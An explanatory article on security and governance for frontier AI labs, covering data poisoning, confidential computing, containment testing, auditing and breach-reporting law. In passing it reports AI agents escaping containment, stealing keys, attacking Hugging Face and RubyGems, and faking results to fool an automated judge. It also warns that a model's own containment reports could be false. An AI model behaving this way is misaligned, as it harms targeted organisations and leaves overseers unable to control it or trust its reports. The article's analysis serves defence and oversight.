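Even an isolated network needs new training data, and an attacker may have altered some of it to change how the model behaves. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software and a person have checked it, but they admit that nobody can yet detect such tampering reliably. People could also read only a tiny part of the text used to train a large model.

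RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would see only scrambled data. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among the measures they considered. Current chips don't meet the requirements of Level 5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the ordinary processor next to them, and commercial products aren't built to resist physical tampering. Since new chips take years to design, companies that want better ones by 2028 have to ask for them now.

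#### Constant testing by AI

Testing may give AI companies the most protection for their money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the simulated network Zero Energy cost $168. A daily test of that size would cost about $61,000 a year, less than one security engineer's salary, though fixing the problems the tests find would cost far more.

OpenAI uses its own models to test their containment, which leaves it relying on a model to report gaps that its staff haven't found yet. This is a weakness because the model's reports could be incomplete or false. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some of their results to fool an automated judge. A company could reduce this risk by having a different model, or a person, repeat some of the tests.

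#### Who should pay

An AI company pays the full cost of its security, but much of the benefit goes to people whom a stolen model might otherwise have harmed. Gekker and colleagues therefore argue that governments should fund security measures that companies can't justify commercially, and share classified warnings about foreign attackers. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from their advice. RAND, which doesn't sell such services, also thought that Level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

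### Does secrecy hamper research and outside scrutiny?

Compartmentalisation would have limited what Hacktron's break-in exposed. If each OpenAI employee had been able to open only the code for their own projects, one stolen login would have given access to only a small part of the company's work.

The argument against limiting access to research within a company is that researchers often make progress by seeing what others are doing. Someone who can't read another team's results may repeat its failed experiments or miss an idea that would have solved their own problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that their top two security levels would substantially restrict ordinary research, with isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each company to decide which methods justify those restrictions. It makes sense to protect a handful of important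 methods this way, but a company that protected everything this way would probably fall behind.

Secrecy can also hide failures. OpenAI's staff reportedly didn't know that their own agents had attacked RubyGems until an outside group worked it out. Employees who can see only their own projects would find it harder to notice such a pattern or warn the board about it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a company's security without publishing its secrets. Independent auditors would see confidential records and interview staff. A few of them could visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report.

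Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. An auditor whom the company pays may also hesitate to criticise it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and researchers to look for other ways to pay auditors. An auditing firm would also hold the secrets of several AI companies, making it as attractive a target as Mercor.

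AI companies can be open about their failures while keeping their methods secret. OpenAI's August report explained how its agents got out, which keys they stole and which alerts its staff misjudged, but a competitor could learn very little from it about training a model.

### Who has to be told about a breach

Companies already have to report many thefts of personal data. In the EU, for example, they usually have 72 hours to tell a regulator. The rules on stolen models and training methods are newer and weaker.

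California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the law doesn't require a company to report a theft that hasn't hurt anyone.

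SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. This makes voluntary promises binding, but the law sets no minimum level of security, so cautious lawyers have a reason to advise promising less.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that have signed it, while Meta said in 2025 that it would not. Companies that sign agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. This is much stricter than California's rule, but the AI Office doesn't have to tell the public.

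OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. Its risk assessments cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting round oversight. This limit matters because most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model.

Companies have varied a lot in how quickly they disclose breaches. Hugging Face announced its July break-in three days after removing the intruders. Fireworks found an intruder on 6 October but took until 6 November to warn Notion that real customer data might be involved. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 forum breach more than a year after it happened. California's law wouldn't require a company to report a breach like that one today, because the intruder took no weights and nobody was hurt. The EU's code might require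 a report, but only to the AI Office and only if the breach counted as serious.

The EU's and California's reporting deadlines both start when the company finds out about an incident. A company with poor logs may therefore never miss a deadline, while one that monitors its systems closely has more to report and looks worse. The three inference providers behind OpenRouter couldn't have reported their intrusions for most of the time that intruders were copying customers' prompts, because they didn't know until Dragos told them.
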